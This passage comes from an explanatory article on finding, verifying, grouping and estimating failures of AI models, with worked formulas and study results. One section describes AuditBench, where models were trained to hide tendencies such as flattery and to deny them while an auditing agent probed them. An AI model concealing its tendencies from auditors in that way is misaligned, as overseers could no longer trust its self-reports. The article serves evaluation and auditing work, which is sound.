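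3. **Filter for novelty.** The program finds the five most similar tasks in the archive. GPT-4o compares them with the new one and decides whether it is "interestingly new". If it isn't, the program discards it.
4. **Test and score.** The tested model reasons about the task and answers it, with five attempts. It passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time. The task then joins the archive, whatever the result.

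Ordinary code scores tasks that have one correct answer, while GPT-4o judges open-ended ones such as short stories.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both the examiner and the model being tested. After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new tasks, which Lu and colleagues sorted into 25 groups. The run cost $450, or about 10 cents per round and 34 cents for each task that passed the novelty filter. Lu and colleagues describe the 10-cent figure as the cost per task.

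The success rates for the 25 groups imply that GPT-4o failed about 143 of the 1,330 tasks, or 11%, so finding each apparent failure cost about $3. Its success rate was 55% for advanced mathematics and 70% for puzzles, but 100% for legal texts, recipes and emotional conversations. The perfect scores are little evidence of ability, because GPT-4o usually judged its own work in those areas.

To check the results, the researchers showed tasks and answers to people who had used chatbots. These people considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The researchers measured agreement between the automatic scores and people's judgments with the F1 score:

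$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of automatically approved answers that people also approved, and $R$ is the share of human-approved answers that the automatic scoring also approved. The F1 score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This score is hard to interpret on its own because F1 depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. A judge that approved everything would score 0.67 if half of the answers were right, and 0.86 if three-quarters were. An appendix describes the scores as class-balanced, which would make 0.86 a fairly good result.

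Automatic scoring and human judgments agreed less on very difficult tasks. The automatic success rate stayed about the same as tasks got harder, while people's estimates of success dropped steeply, which suggests the automatic scoring was too generous. But people had at most two minutes per task and earned 25 cents for each, so some of their judgments of very hard tasks were probably wrong too.

Some of the published examples are also weaker than they seem. In one reported failure, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which is correct if the instructions are read literally, because the capitalized sentence no longer contained "dog" in lower case. One reported success is a variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about five houses. The version printed in full matches a puzzle published in *Life International*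 in 1962 almost word for word, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer. Other examples are more convincing. In one, GPT-4o started with 5, added 3, multiplied by 2, subtracted 4 and got 10 instead of 12.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the examiner and GPT-4o was still the model being tested, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Many were much stranger, such as inventing a language for aliens that communicate by echolocation. GPT-4o again failed about a tenth of them. But tasks like these are very hard to score, so it isn't clear that the larger archive reveals more about GPT-4o's limits.

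The models in these experiments date from 2024, so their particular failures are weak evidence about current models. Later work has used similar methods for other purposes. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) develops new models by merging existing ones while a language model writes increasingly varied tasks for them. The prompts are very similar to those of Automated Capability Discovery. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has an examiner break a domain into capabilities, then chooses which to test next so that results on a few give a good estimate of performance on the rest. Neither paper repeats the original search on the leading models of late 2026.

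### Keeping the worst failure in every cell

A novelty filter prevents repetition but doesn't ensure that a search covers any particular part of a domain. Quality-diversity search ensures this coverage by dividing the domain into cells and keeping the worst failure found in each.

Suppose a tester wants to know where a model goes wrong when it adjusts recipes to serve more people. The tester chooses two features, the number of ingredients and the units. Each cell in this invented example holds the recipe with the largest share of wrong amounts so far:

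| | Metric | Cups and spoons | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 ingredients | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 6–10 ingredients | 10% | 30% | empty |
| More than 10 ingredients | 15% | 25% | 40% |

At each step, the program picks a recipe from the grid, makes a small random change and tests the model on the result. Suppose it takes the recipe with a 30% error and changes half of the amounts to grams. The new recipe belongs in the empty cell, so the program keeps it whatever its error. If the cell had already held a recipe, the program would have replaced it only if the new one caused a larger error.

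A search for the single worst failure would soon concentrate on long recipes with mixed units. The grid keeps milder failures too, and a small change to a mild failure in one cell may produce a severe one in the next. This version of the method, MAP-Elites, dates from 2015.

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used it on TiZero, a program that plays simulated football (soccer). TiZero had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier programs by a wide margin. They divided the field into a grid of 160 cells and sorted situations by which cell the ball was in. To create a new situation, they took one from the grid and moved the ball and the players slightly.

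A bad result doesn't prove that TiZero played badly, since some positions are hopeless for anyone. The researchers therefore gave the same position to another program and compared the results. They measured the difference as regret:

$$\text{regret} = V(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is TiZero, $\pi_R$ is the other program, and $V(a, b)$ is the average result when $a$ starts from the position against $b$. A goal for $a$ counts as 1, a goal for $b$ as −1, and no goal as 0. If the other program usually scores from a position and TiZero never does, the regret is close to 1, and TiZero has missed a chance to score. The other programs were 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple bots, each with its own grid.

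On random positions, average regret was slightly below zero, so a random sample would have suggested that TiZero had nothing to learn from these weaker programs. On the positions in the finished grids, the weaker programs scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. A second comparison kept the grid but filled it with new random positions instead of modifying earlier ones. It did about as well as the full method at first and then fell behind, so building on earlier failures helped.

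In these positions, TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside, a mistake that had apparently done it little harm in ordinary games. It also sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and mainly tried to block opponents rather than tackle them, so a slow opponent could walk past three defenders and score.

Some entries in the grid are probably due to luck. The researchers averaged only four repetitions for each position, and the grid keeps the highest value. Suppose both programs score from a position half the time, so the true regret is 0. In four attempts each, there is a 1 in 256 chance that the other program scores every time and TiZero never does. A search that tries thousands of positions will record some of these chance results as severe failures, so the recurring patterns are much better evidence than any single cell.

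### Training an examiner to find mistakes

The examiner in Automated Capability Discovery sees earlier results but doesn't learn from them permanently. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained an examiner with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward. The examiner looked at a photograph and asked questions about it, the tested model answered, and a larger model checked both the question and the answer. The reward for each question was

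$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{opening}})\; V\,(1 - C) \;-\; \lambda_2\,(1 - V)$$

where $V$ is 1 for a valid question, $C$ is 1 for a correct answer, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the reward and the penalty. The examiner therefore gains only from a valid question that the tested model gets wrong, and loses something for an invalid one.

The two $\delta$ terms reward variety. The first is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest question the model has already got wrong about that photograph. The second is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is how often the question's first two tokens have already appeared. For example, if a question has a similarity of 0.7 and starts with "How many", which has appeared nine times, the terms add up to $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$. For a question with a similarity of 0.2 and a new opening, they add up to $0.8 + 1 = 1.8$.

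The main experiment used 1,000 photographs, with the same 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, as both examiner and tested model. Of the comparison methods, ConMe was the best at provoking mistakes. It gives the examiner written instructions and shows it the tested model's answers once.

| Examiner | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills covered | Variety of openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
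| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 | 0.30 |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 107 | 0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning without variety rewards | 89.7% | 66.7% | 108 | 0.16 |

The questions from the study's method required 126 different skills, such as reading signs or comparing parts, compared with 109 for the best alternative. The study's conclusion describes this as finding 16% more failures, but the counts include questions that the model answered correctly. The share of wrong answers is better evidence that the method works.

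Comparing search methods by failure rate alone can mislead. Without the variety rewards, the examiner provoked mistakes two-thirds of the time, more often than any other method compared, but it did so by repeating a few kinds of question, such as "How many...".

An independent model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the final results. People agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether the tested model had failed, so the exact failure rates are uncertain. The comparison between methods is still useful if scoring errors affect all of them about equally, but they may affect the trained examiner differently because its questions became longer and more complicated. One was about a traffic light to the left of a train and southwest of a stop sign.

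The tested models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. The same small examiner provoked mistakes in the 8-billion-parameter model only 29% of the time. A larger, 7-billion-parameter examiner raised this to 39%. As tested models improve, their examiners will probably have to improve too.

### Ordinary inputs that break a learned simulator

An extra problem in searching learned simulators for failures is that it's often easy to break a network by changing an image in ways that would never happen in reality. In *Where World Models Break* (August 2026), Shi, Liang and colleagues accept only natural inputs, meaning starting conditions and actions that the real environment allows, such as a different starting place for a robot. They also require evidence that a failure recurs under new random conditions, and they check whether it persists when the input changes slightly.

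Their method, BASIN-LENS, describes each input as a list of fields, such as where the robot, a block and the goal are. It looks for new candidates in two ways. One is to take a bad input and replace a single field with another allowed value. The other uses a statistical model that predicts the error $\mu(x)$ for each untested input, along with its uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, and favors inputs with a high value of

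$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\beta$ controls how much the search explores. Suppose $\beta$ is 1. An input with a predicted error of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.4 scores 1.2, so it ranks above one with a predicted error of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The first might turn out to be much worse than expected.

The main test used a simulator of PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block toward a goal. Each search could try 64 of the 12,016 valid inputs. The researchers ran each input with eight random seeds and scored it by the average of its four largest errors. BASIN-LENS found an input above their threshold for a severe error in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search. The statistical model alone, a standard method called GP-UCB, succeeded in 40.6% of runs. The difference between GP-UCB and BASIN-LENS could be due to chance ($p = 0.061$), although BASIN-LENS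 did slightly but significantly better on the average score of the worst input found.

The random-search result implies that roughly 0.2% of the inputs were above the threshold. At that rate, random search would need about 440 tries to match BASIN-LENS, or seven times as many. That might be fine if each try takes a second, but not if it takes an hour with a real robot.

The failures recurred on new seeds, though the difference was modest. The inputs that BASIN-LENS had selected had an average error of 1.31, compared with 1.19 for the default starting condition. A test of neighboring inputs gave stronger evidence. Inputs one small step from the worst ones had an average error of 1.25, while those around randomly chosen inputs averaged 0.55, so the failures cover small regions rather than isolated points. In another environment, TwoRooms, changing only the starting place raised the error in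 a predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels.

GP-UCB did slightly better than BASIN-LENS when inputs varied in only one factor. In four studies of simulators for Atari games, either random search or a standard statistical search did best. Shi and colleagues warn that natural inputs aren't necessarily common, so their results don't show how often a simulator would fail in use.

### Choosing a searcher

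If a small random sample of real work contains plenty of serious failures, the tester can work on those first. If it contains none, the choice of search method depends mostly on how well the tester can describe the domain.

When inputs consist of a few fields with known values, such as a robot's starting position, a statistical search makes good use of a limited number of tests. A grid gives better coverage when the tester can name two or three features that matter, which in customer service could be the type of complaint and the length of the conversation, and a program can make small changes to an input. If nobody can name the important features, an examiner model can propose tasks across the whole domain with little effort. Training an examiner makes sense mainly for a model that many people will use, because the training takes thousands of questions and the resulting examiner is specific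 to the tested model.

People are slower, but they know things about a job that may not be in any model's training data. A nurse who has seen a chatbot misread a handwritten chart can give the examiner a starting point it might never have generated. Whoever searches, someone still has to verify the failures, group them and estimate how many remain. Newer tools such as ProbeLLM partly automate the grouping.

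An examiner's own blind spots limit the failures it can find. It may never propose a task in some area, or it may propose one and score it wrongly. For example, if GPT-4o has a historical date wrong, it may put that date in the answer key and mark its own wrong answer as correct. Comparison programs have the same limitation, so the football study couldn't detect a mistake that TiZero shared with all 51 other programs.

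In the vision experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model failed 23.5% of the time when the 3-billion-parameter examiner asked it about software interfaces, and Jain and colleagues listed this among the weaknesses that larger models mostly overcome. When the 7-billion-parameter examiner asked about the same skill, the model failed 50% of the time. The smaller examiner's questions had been too easy to reveal the weakness. The trained examiners also missed six skills that simpler methods had covered, including recognizing clouds.

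Lu and colleagues recommend using several different examiners, as does *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*. If three examiners each miss 30% of failures and their misses are independent, together they miss only 2.7% ($0.3^3$), but if they all miss the same ones, they still miss 30%. Models that learned from much of the same text probably miss many of the same failures, so a second examiner from another company is likely to help less than it would if its misses were independent. Adding people, or programs that check answers by calculation, should help more because they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the models.

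## Verifying failures, grouping them and estimating what was missed

A search for failures produces a long list of answers that a verifier marked wrong. Some of these answers will turn out to be right, and many of the others will be examples of the same problem. The list also can't show how many kinds of failure the search missed.

### False discoveries

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked how many apparent failures were real. They sampled questions from fifteen older benchmarks on which leading models already scored very well, gave each question to several models, and read every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the failures came from bad questions or wrong reference answers. They threw out 26 of the 300 grade-school word problems in their sample of the benchmark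 GSM8K, including one that mentioned ten stalls of cows in one sentence and twenty in the next.

But some of the failures were real. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the tested models said "it" was the pen, not the coffee. A developer who blamed all the remaining errors on the benchmark would have missed this one.

Graders, including human ones, also make mistakes. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a group of requests on which GPT-4 ranked below far weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters had preferred models that complied over models that refused. When an automated grader gives a model 0% over many attempts, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises checking for a broken task or grader before concluding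 that the model can't do the task.

Chance can create false patterns too. Suppose a model randomly gets each of 1,000 easy questions wrong 5% of the time. One pass through the questions will produce about 50 failures, and someone who reads them may well find a theme. If the model answers the same 50 questions again, it will get only two or three wrong.

### Checking a list of failures

A reasonable procedure has four steps:

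1. **Repeat each input.** Calculate its failure rate from the new attempts only, because the attempt that put it on the list was a failure by definition.
2. **Get an independent answer.** Calculate it, look it up, or ask someone who hasn't seen the reference answer. Another model is less useful because it may make the same mistake.
3. **Have people check a random sample of the failures.** If they confirm 40 of 50, about 80% of the list is probably real, with a margin of error from roughly 67% to 89%.
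4. **Have people check a random sample of the successes.** Otherwise, nobody will notice the failures that the verifier missed.

Testing each prompt only a few times can miss many prompts that sometimes fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 risky prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. With five attempts per prompt, 771 prompts produced an unsafe answer at least once. In a separate run with 150 attempts per prompt, 1,554 did. The share of unsafe answers was 7.5% in both runs, so five attempts were enough to measure the average but missed about half of the prompts that could fail. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five attempts and a 22% chance of passing all 150.

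More attempts also give the verifier more chances to be wrong. The automated judge in this study agreed with a person on only 80% of 200 answers. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, it will flag 14% of safe prompts at least once in 150 attempts. For one model, Broadwater and Broadwater found "hidden failures" in 16% of the prompts that had passed the first five attempts. For another, Gemma 3n, the figure was 3.8%, so the judge's false alarms may be rarer than one in 1,000. Still, someone should read the flagged answer before counting a single flag in 150 attempts as a failure.

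Testers can choose which prompts to repeat instead of running every prompt 150 times. The researchers trained a program on the results of the first five attempts to predict which of the remaining prompts would fail later. The 10% it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures. Choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well, finding 24%.

### How ProbeLLM searches

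*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines searching, checking and grouping in one system. The system starts with benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong and grows two trees of new questions from them. Each new question should cover a new topic in the broad tree, and vary an earlier question in the local tree. GPT-5.2 was the examiner in the main experiments.

To decide which branch to extend, the program gives each branch $v$ below a parent $u$ a score:

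$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the program has visited a branch to generate a question, $E$ is the number of those questions the model got wrong, and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term is the branch's failure rate so far, and the second is a bonus for branches the program has rarely tried.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the program has visited the parent 12 times. A branch about dates has produced 4 failures in 10 questions, and a branch about currencies has produced none in 2. Their scores are

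$$0.4 + \sqrt{\frac{2.485}{10}} \approx 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 + \sqrt{\frac{2.485}{2}} \approx 1.11$$

The program therefore tries currencies next, although that branch hasn't produced a failure yet. If the model gets two more currency questions right, the branch's score drops to 0.81 and the program returns to dates, which by then score 0.91. The program uses the same kind of score to choose between the broad and local trees.

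For a broad question, the program sorts the existing questions by topic, shows the examiner a typical one from each group, and asks for a different kind of question. For a local one, the examiner changes a detail, such as a name. The examiner can run Python code and search the web to write a question and work out the reference answer. If its code fails, it can try again up to three times before the program discards the question. GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's answer with the reference.

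ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite correct answer. This makes the verdicts more reliable, but it means the system can't currently search for bad advice or poor judgment.

### Turning failure cases into failure modes

Grouping failures by topic can hide their causes. A model might fail one chemistry question because it converts grams to ounces incorrectly, and another because it gets a boiling point wrong. If it also fails a cooking question because of the same conversion error, a developer would want to see the two conversion failures together.

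ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 describe what went wrong in each answer, then adds this description to the question. It turns the combined text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program, HDBSCAN, then finds dense groups of embeddings and labels isolated ones as noise.

Next, a language model describes what the failures in each group have in common. It receives typical failures from the middle of the group, along with failures from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. For example, suppose all the failures involve counting the days between two dates, but the tested model gets similar questions right whenever the dates don't span February 29. Then "leap years" is a better description than "date arithmetic".

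The description is still a guess, so the tester should check it on new questions. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, explain why with an example. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that collects only the other 10% could give the impression that the model always fails on such photographs.

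EvalTree avoids this problem by sorting all of a benchmark's questions into a tree of skills, whether the model got them right or wrong. It then tests whether accuracy in each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini got 75% of questions about combinations and arrangements right, but only 49% of those that used trigonometry to analyze shapes. Testing many branches will produce some false alarms, though. With 200 independent branches, no real weaknesses and a 5% significance level, about ten branches would look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this, and leave users to allow for it when choosing the threshold.

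### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 questions for each of five benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31–90% of the answers were wrong. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the search concentrates on questions the models are likely to get wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered 71–90% of ProbeLLM's questions incorrectly, compared with 38–67% of those from an earlier tool called AutoDetect. Each question cost less than 10 cents on average.

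For four models, the researchers compared ProbeLLM's groups of failures with those found on the original benchmarks. ProbeLLM produced 10 to 19 groups per model, while the benchmarks produced two to six. ProbeLLM's groups were also smaller, averaging 11 to 14 failures instead of 25 to 114.

Five people checked samples of the results. They judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct and agreed with every verdict by the judge that they reviewed. They also looked at sets of five failures, each with one from a different group, and correctly identified that one 93% of the time.

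Wrong references make up a larger share of a better model's apparent failures, because the model makes fewer real mistakes. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of its questions. If 6.4% of the references were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered those questions correctly, they would account for about a fifth of its apparent failures.

The choice of examiner may make this worse. GPT-5.2's error rate was 32% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger examiners expose more severe failures, but Llama is the weaker of these two, and its questions may have had more wrong references. The number of groups also isn't a fixed property of the tested model. GPT-5.2 had five in a comparison of GPT models, but ten with either Claude or Llama as the examiner.

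The researchers also varied parts of the search. Searching deeper raised error rates on four of the five benchmarks, while changing the balance between broad and local questions had no clear effect. They didn't test whether adding error descriptions to the embeddings improves the groups, which is a pity because adding them is one of the system's main ideas.

The groups are only fairly stable. Huang and colleagues repeated the clustering with different settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55–82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. Between 32% and 51% of the failures were noise and belonged to no group. That is better than AutoDetect's 61%, but it leaves many failures unexplained. Some of them may be the first examples of rare failure modes.

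### Planting blind spots to test a search

Researchers can find out what a search misses by running it on a model with known blind spots. Plumb and colleagues did this with image classifiers. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks to detect squares, but deliberately mislabeled some kinds of training image, such as those containing both a square and a circle. The networks were almost always wrong on the mislabeled kinds of image and about 99% accurate on the rest.

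The researchers tested four discovery methods on 100 such networks, each with one to three planted blind spots. A method could propose up to ten groups of images. A group counted as correct if at least 80% of its images came from one blind spot. A blind spot counted as found if the method's correct groups covered at least 80% of it. The discovery rate is the share of planted blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of proposed groups that were incorrect.

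| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. They couldn't calculate false discovery rates for photographs, because a network trained on them may have blind spots that nobody planted. The methods also found a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had more of them, partly because they merged several into one group. A group drawn equally from two blind spots doesn't count as finding either, even if every image in it is a real failure.

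Zeng and colleagues tested three methods of grouping language models' failures, and didn't need to train a model to do it. They chose ten weaknesses, generated artificial benchmark results with lower scores on the relevant questions, and checked how well each method recovered the weaknesses. EvalTree usually did best. This tests grouping in isolation, but it can't show whether a search would have found the failures.

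In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then had ten guesses at each model's tendency. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the tested model to continue.

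The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. With the best tool, the agent identified 83–87% of behaviors that models had learned from documents describing them. When models had learned from example conversations, the tool helped much less, and its benefit largely disappeared after stronger training against confessing. False discoveries don't lower the scores, because one correct guess in ten counts as a success.

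Planted blind spots can give a rough estimate of how many a search missed. If the search finds 8 of 10 planted blind spots and 40 natural ones, there may be about 50 natural ones in total, since 40 is 80% of 50. This estimate is probably too low, because people tend to plant the kinds of problem they can already imagine.

### Estimating how many failures belong to unseen modes

Another estimate needs no planting. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953, based on wartime code-breaking work with Alan Turing. Suppose a tester collects $N$ failures at random and sorts them into modes, and $f_1$ of the modes appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is

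$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{N}$$

If 200 failures include 12 modes seen only once, about 6% of further failures should belong to new modes. If the model fails on 2% of requests, failures from new modes would affect 0.12% of all requests, or 1,200 a day for a service that handles a million requests a day.

*Forking* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let $p_k$ be the share of all failures that belong to mode $k$. The chance that $N$ random failures all miss this mode is $(1-p_k)^N$, so the chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen mode is

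$$M = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^N$$

A mode appears exactly once among $N+1$ failures when one failure belongs to it and the other $N$ do not. Any of the $N+1$ failures could be that one, so the expected number of modes seen once is $(N+1)\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^N$, or $(N+1)M$. Dividing the number of modes seen once by the number of failures therefore estimates $M$. With 200 failures, the difference between $N$ and $N+1$ hardly matters.

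The estimate can be far off for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, this is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true figure from 0% to 42%. The error will usually be much smaller, but guaranteeing one below 5 points would take more than 10,000 failures.

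The estimate also doesn't show how many modes are missing or how harmful they are. The 6% could come from one unseen mode or from hundreds. A related formula, used in *UCS* (2026), estimates how many new modes would appear in a further search $t$ times as large:

$$\hat U = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \cdots$$

where $f_2$ is the number of modes seen twice, and so on. With 12 modes seen once, 5 seen twice and 2 seen three times, and ignoring more common ones, a search of the same size should find about 9 new modes. For a search three times as large, the estimate is 45, but a single extra mode seen three times would raise it to 72. Researchers therefore smooth the formula before using it for large values of $t$. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) does this to estimate how much a language model knows but hasn't yet expressed.

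Automatic grouping can make both estimates wrong. HDBSCAN needs several similar failures to form a group, so it labels a mode seen once as noise. *UCS*, which counts clusters of examples, has an option to leave noise out. If a tester left out the noise when counting failure modes, $f_1$ would be 0 and the Good-Turing estimate would always be 0%. Someone has to review the failures labeled as noise and separate one-off failure modes from bad questions.

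### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

Good-Turing assumes that the failures are independent draws from the same source as future ones, and an adaptive search violates this. Suppose ProbeLLM finds one leap-year failure and the examiner writes five variations that also fail. The mode then has six examples instead of one, so the estimate of unseen failures falls, even though the variations give no information about other modes. A novelty filter raises the estimate instead. Automated Capability Discovery was still finding new kinds of task late in its run, but it rejected anything too similar to earlier tasks, so its archive can't show how often users would run into something new.

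A better approach is to keep a separate random sample of real requests. If the model fails on 40 sampled requests and 30 of those failures fit modes the search already found, about a quarter of ordinary failures fall outside those modes. With only 40 failures, the true share could be from about 14% to 40%.

Some methods search adaptively while keeping track of how probable the results are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study extremely long or repetitive answers. The program draws prompts from a fixed random process and keeps those with the most extreme answers, perhaps the top 10%. It then generates more prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, in proportion to how likely the original process was to produce them, and repeats the selection. After three rounds that each keep 10%, the remaining prompts represent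 $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of the original distribution.

The researchers applied this to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate a probability with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and they point out that the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often users would see such answers.

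### Forecasting a rare behavior

Testers sometimes know which behavior they are worried about but haven't seen it yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely such a behavior is to appear when a model handles many more queries than anyone could test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behavior. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a small chance of doing so, and most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest chances.

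The researchers convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they found that it roughly follows

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and under this rule each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it to two-thirds of its previous size. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

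Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

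Even if no single query is very risky, many together can be. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

These forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones, which may not hold if attackers change tactics. The researchers checked them on query sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test, far short of the billions of queries that popular models receive. The method also can't discover a failure mode, because someone has to define the behavior before measuring it.

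Measuring small probabilities normally takes many answers per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples. The method samples from an altered, less safe version of the model, then corrects for how much more likely that version is than the original to give each answer.

### When to stop

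ProbeLLM stops after a fixed number of questions or failures. This limits the compute it uses, but the stopping point doesn't depend on whether the search is still finding anything new.

A tester with a random sample of failures can use the Good-Turing estimate to decide whether to continue. If the estimate is 6%, another 50 failures should include about three from new modes. If each failure costs $10 to find and check, the 50 cost $500, or about $170 for each of those three. This would be a bargain for a model that suggests drug doses, but probably not for one that drafts routine emails.

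The tester should choose the batch size and the stopping point in advance. Someone who recalculates the estimate after every failure and stops as soon as it looks low will often stop on an estimate that is low by chance. If a planned batch of 300 random failures contains no new mode, unseen modes probably account for less than 1% of failures. Before stopping, the tester should also plant a few blind spots and check that the search finds most of them.

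### What to report

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) warns that people may make bad deployment decisions based on benchmarks whose reliability they can't easily judge. A list of failures can mislead in the same way if readers don't know how the tester found them. The table shows what a short report might contain for an invented model that answers questions about train tickets.

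| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain searched | Questions in English about fares and refunds: 2,000 random requests from May and 3,000 questions from an examiner model |
| Budget | 5,000 questions with three attempts each, costing $900; the search stopped at its planned limit |
| Verifier | A fare calculator for prices and a second model for everything else; staff checked 100 verdicts and disagreed with 6 |
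| Rates | 42 of the 2,000 random requests failed on the first attempt (2.1%, margin of error 1.6–2.8%), and 9 of these failures fit no known mode; 31% of the examiner's questions failed, which isn't an estimate for ordinary use |
| Boundaries | The model miscalculates group refunds when one passenger has a discount card, but gets them right for single passengers and for groups without cards |
| Untested areas | Other languages, spoken questions, and the new fares that took effect in June |

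The boundaries are useful to whoever has to fix the model. A developer told only that the model is "bad at refunds" might collect thousands of examples of every kind of refund, while one who has read the entry in the table could collect a much smaller set. The successes just outside the boundary are also good tests of whether a repair has broken something that used to work.

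## Choosing a repair from the diagnosis and checking that it worked

The same failure mode can have several different causes, and each may need a different repair. For example, the orbit model predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but it didn't follow Newton's law after fine-tuning on examples of gravitational force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues looked for the cause first instead of starting with the obvious repairs, more data or a larger network. They attributed the failure to three design choices: how the model received positions, how it handled its own errors, and how much of the past it had access to.

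### What was wrong with the orbit model

Vafa and colleagues gave the model positions as tokens. They split each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun), into 7,000 equal bins. A network treats each bin as a separate label, and before training each one gets a random embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Bin 3,500 therefore starts out no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, and the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbors.

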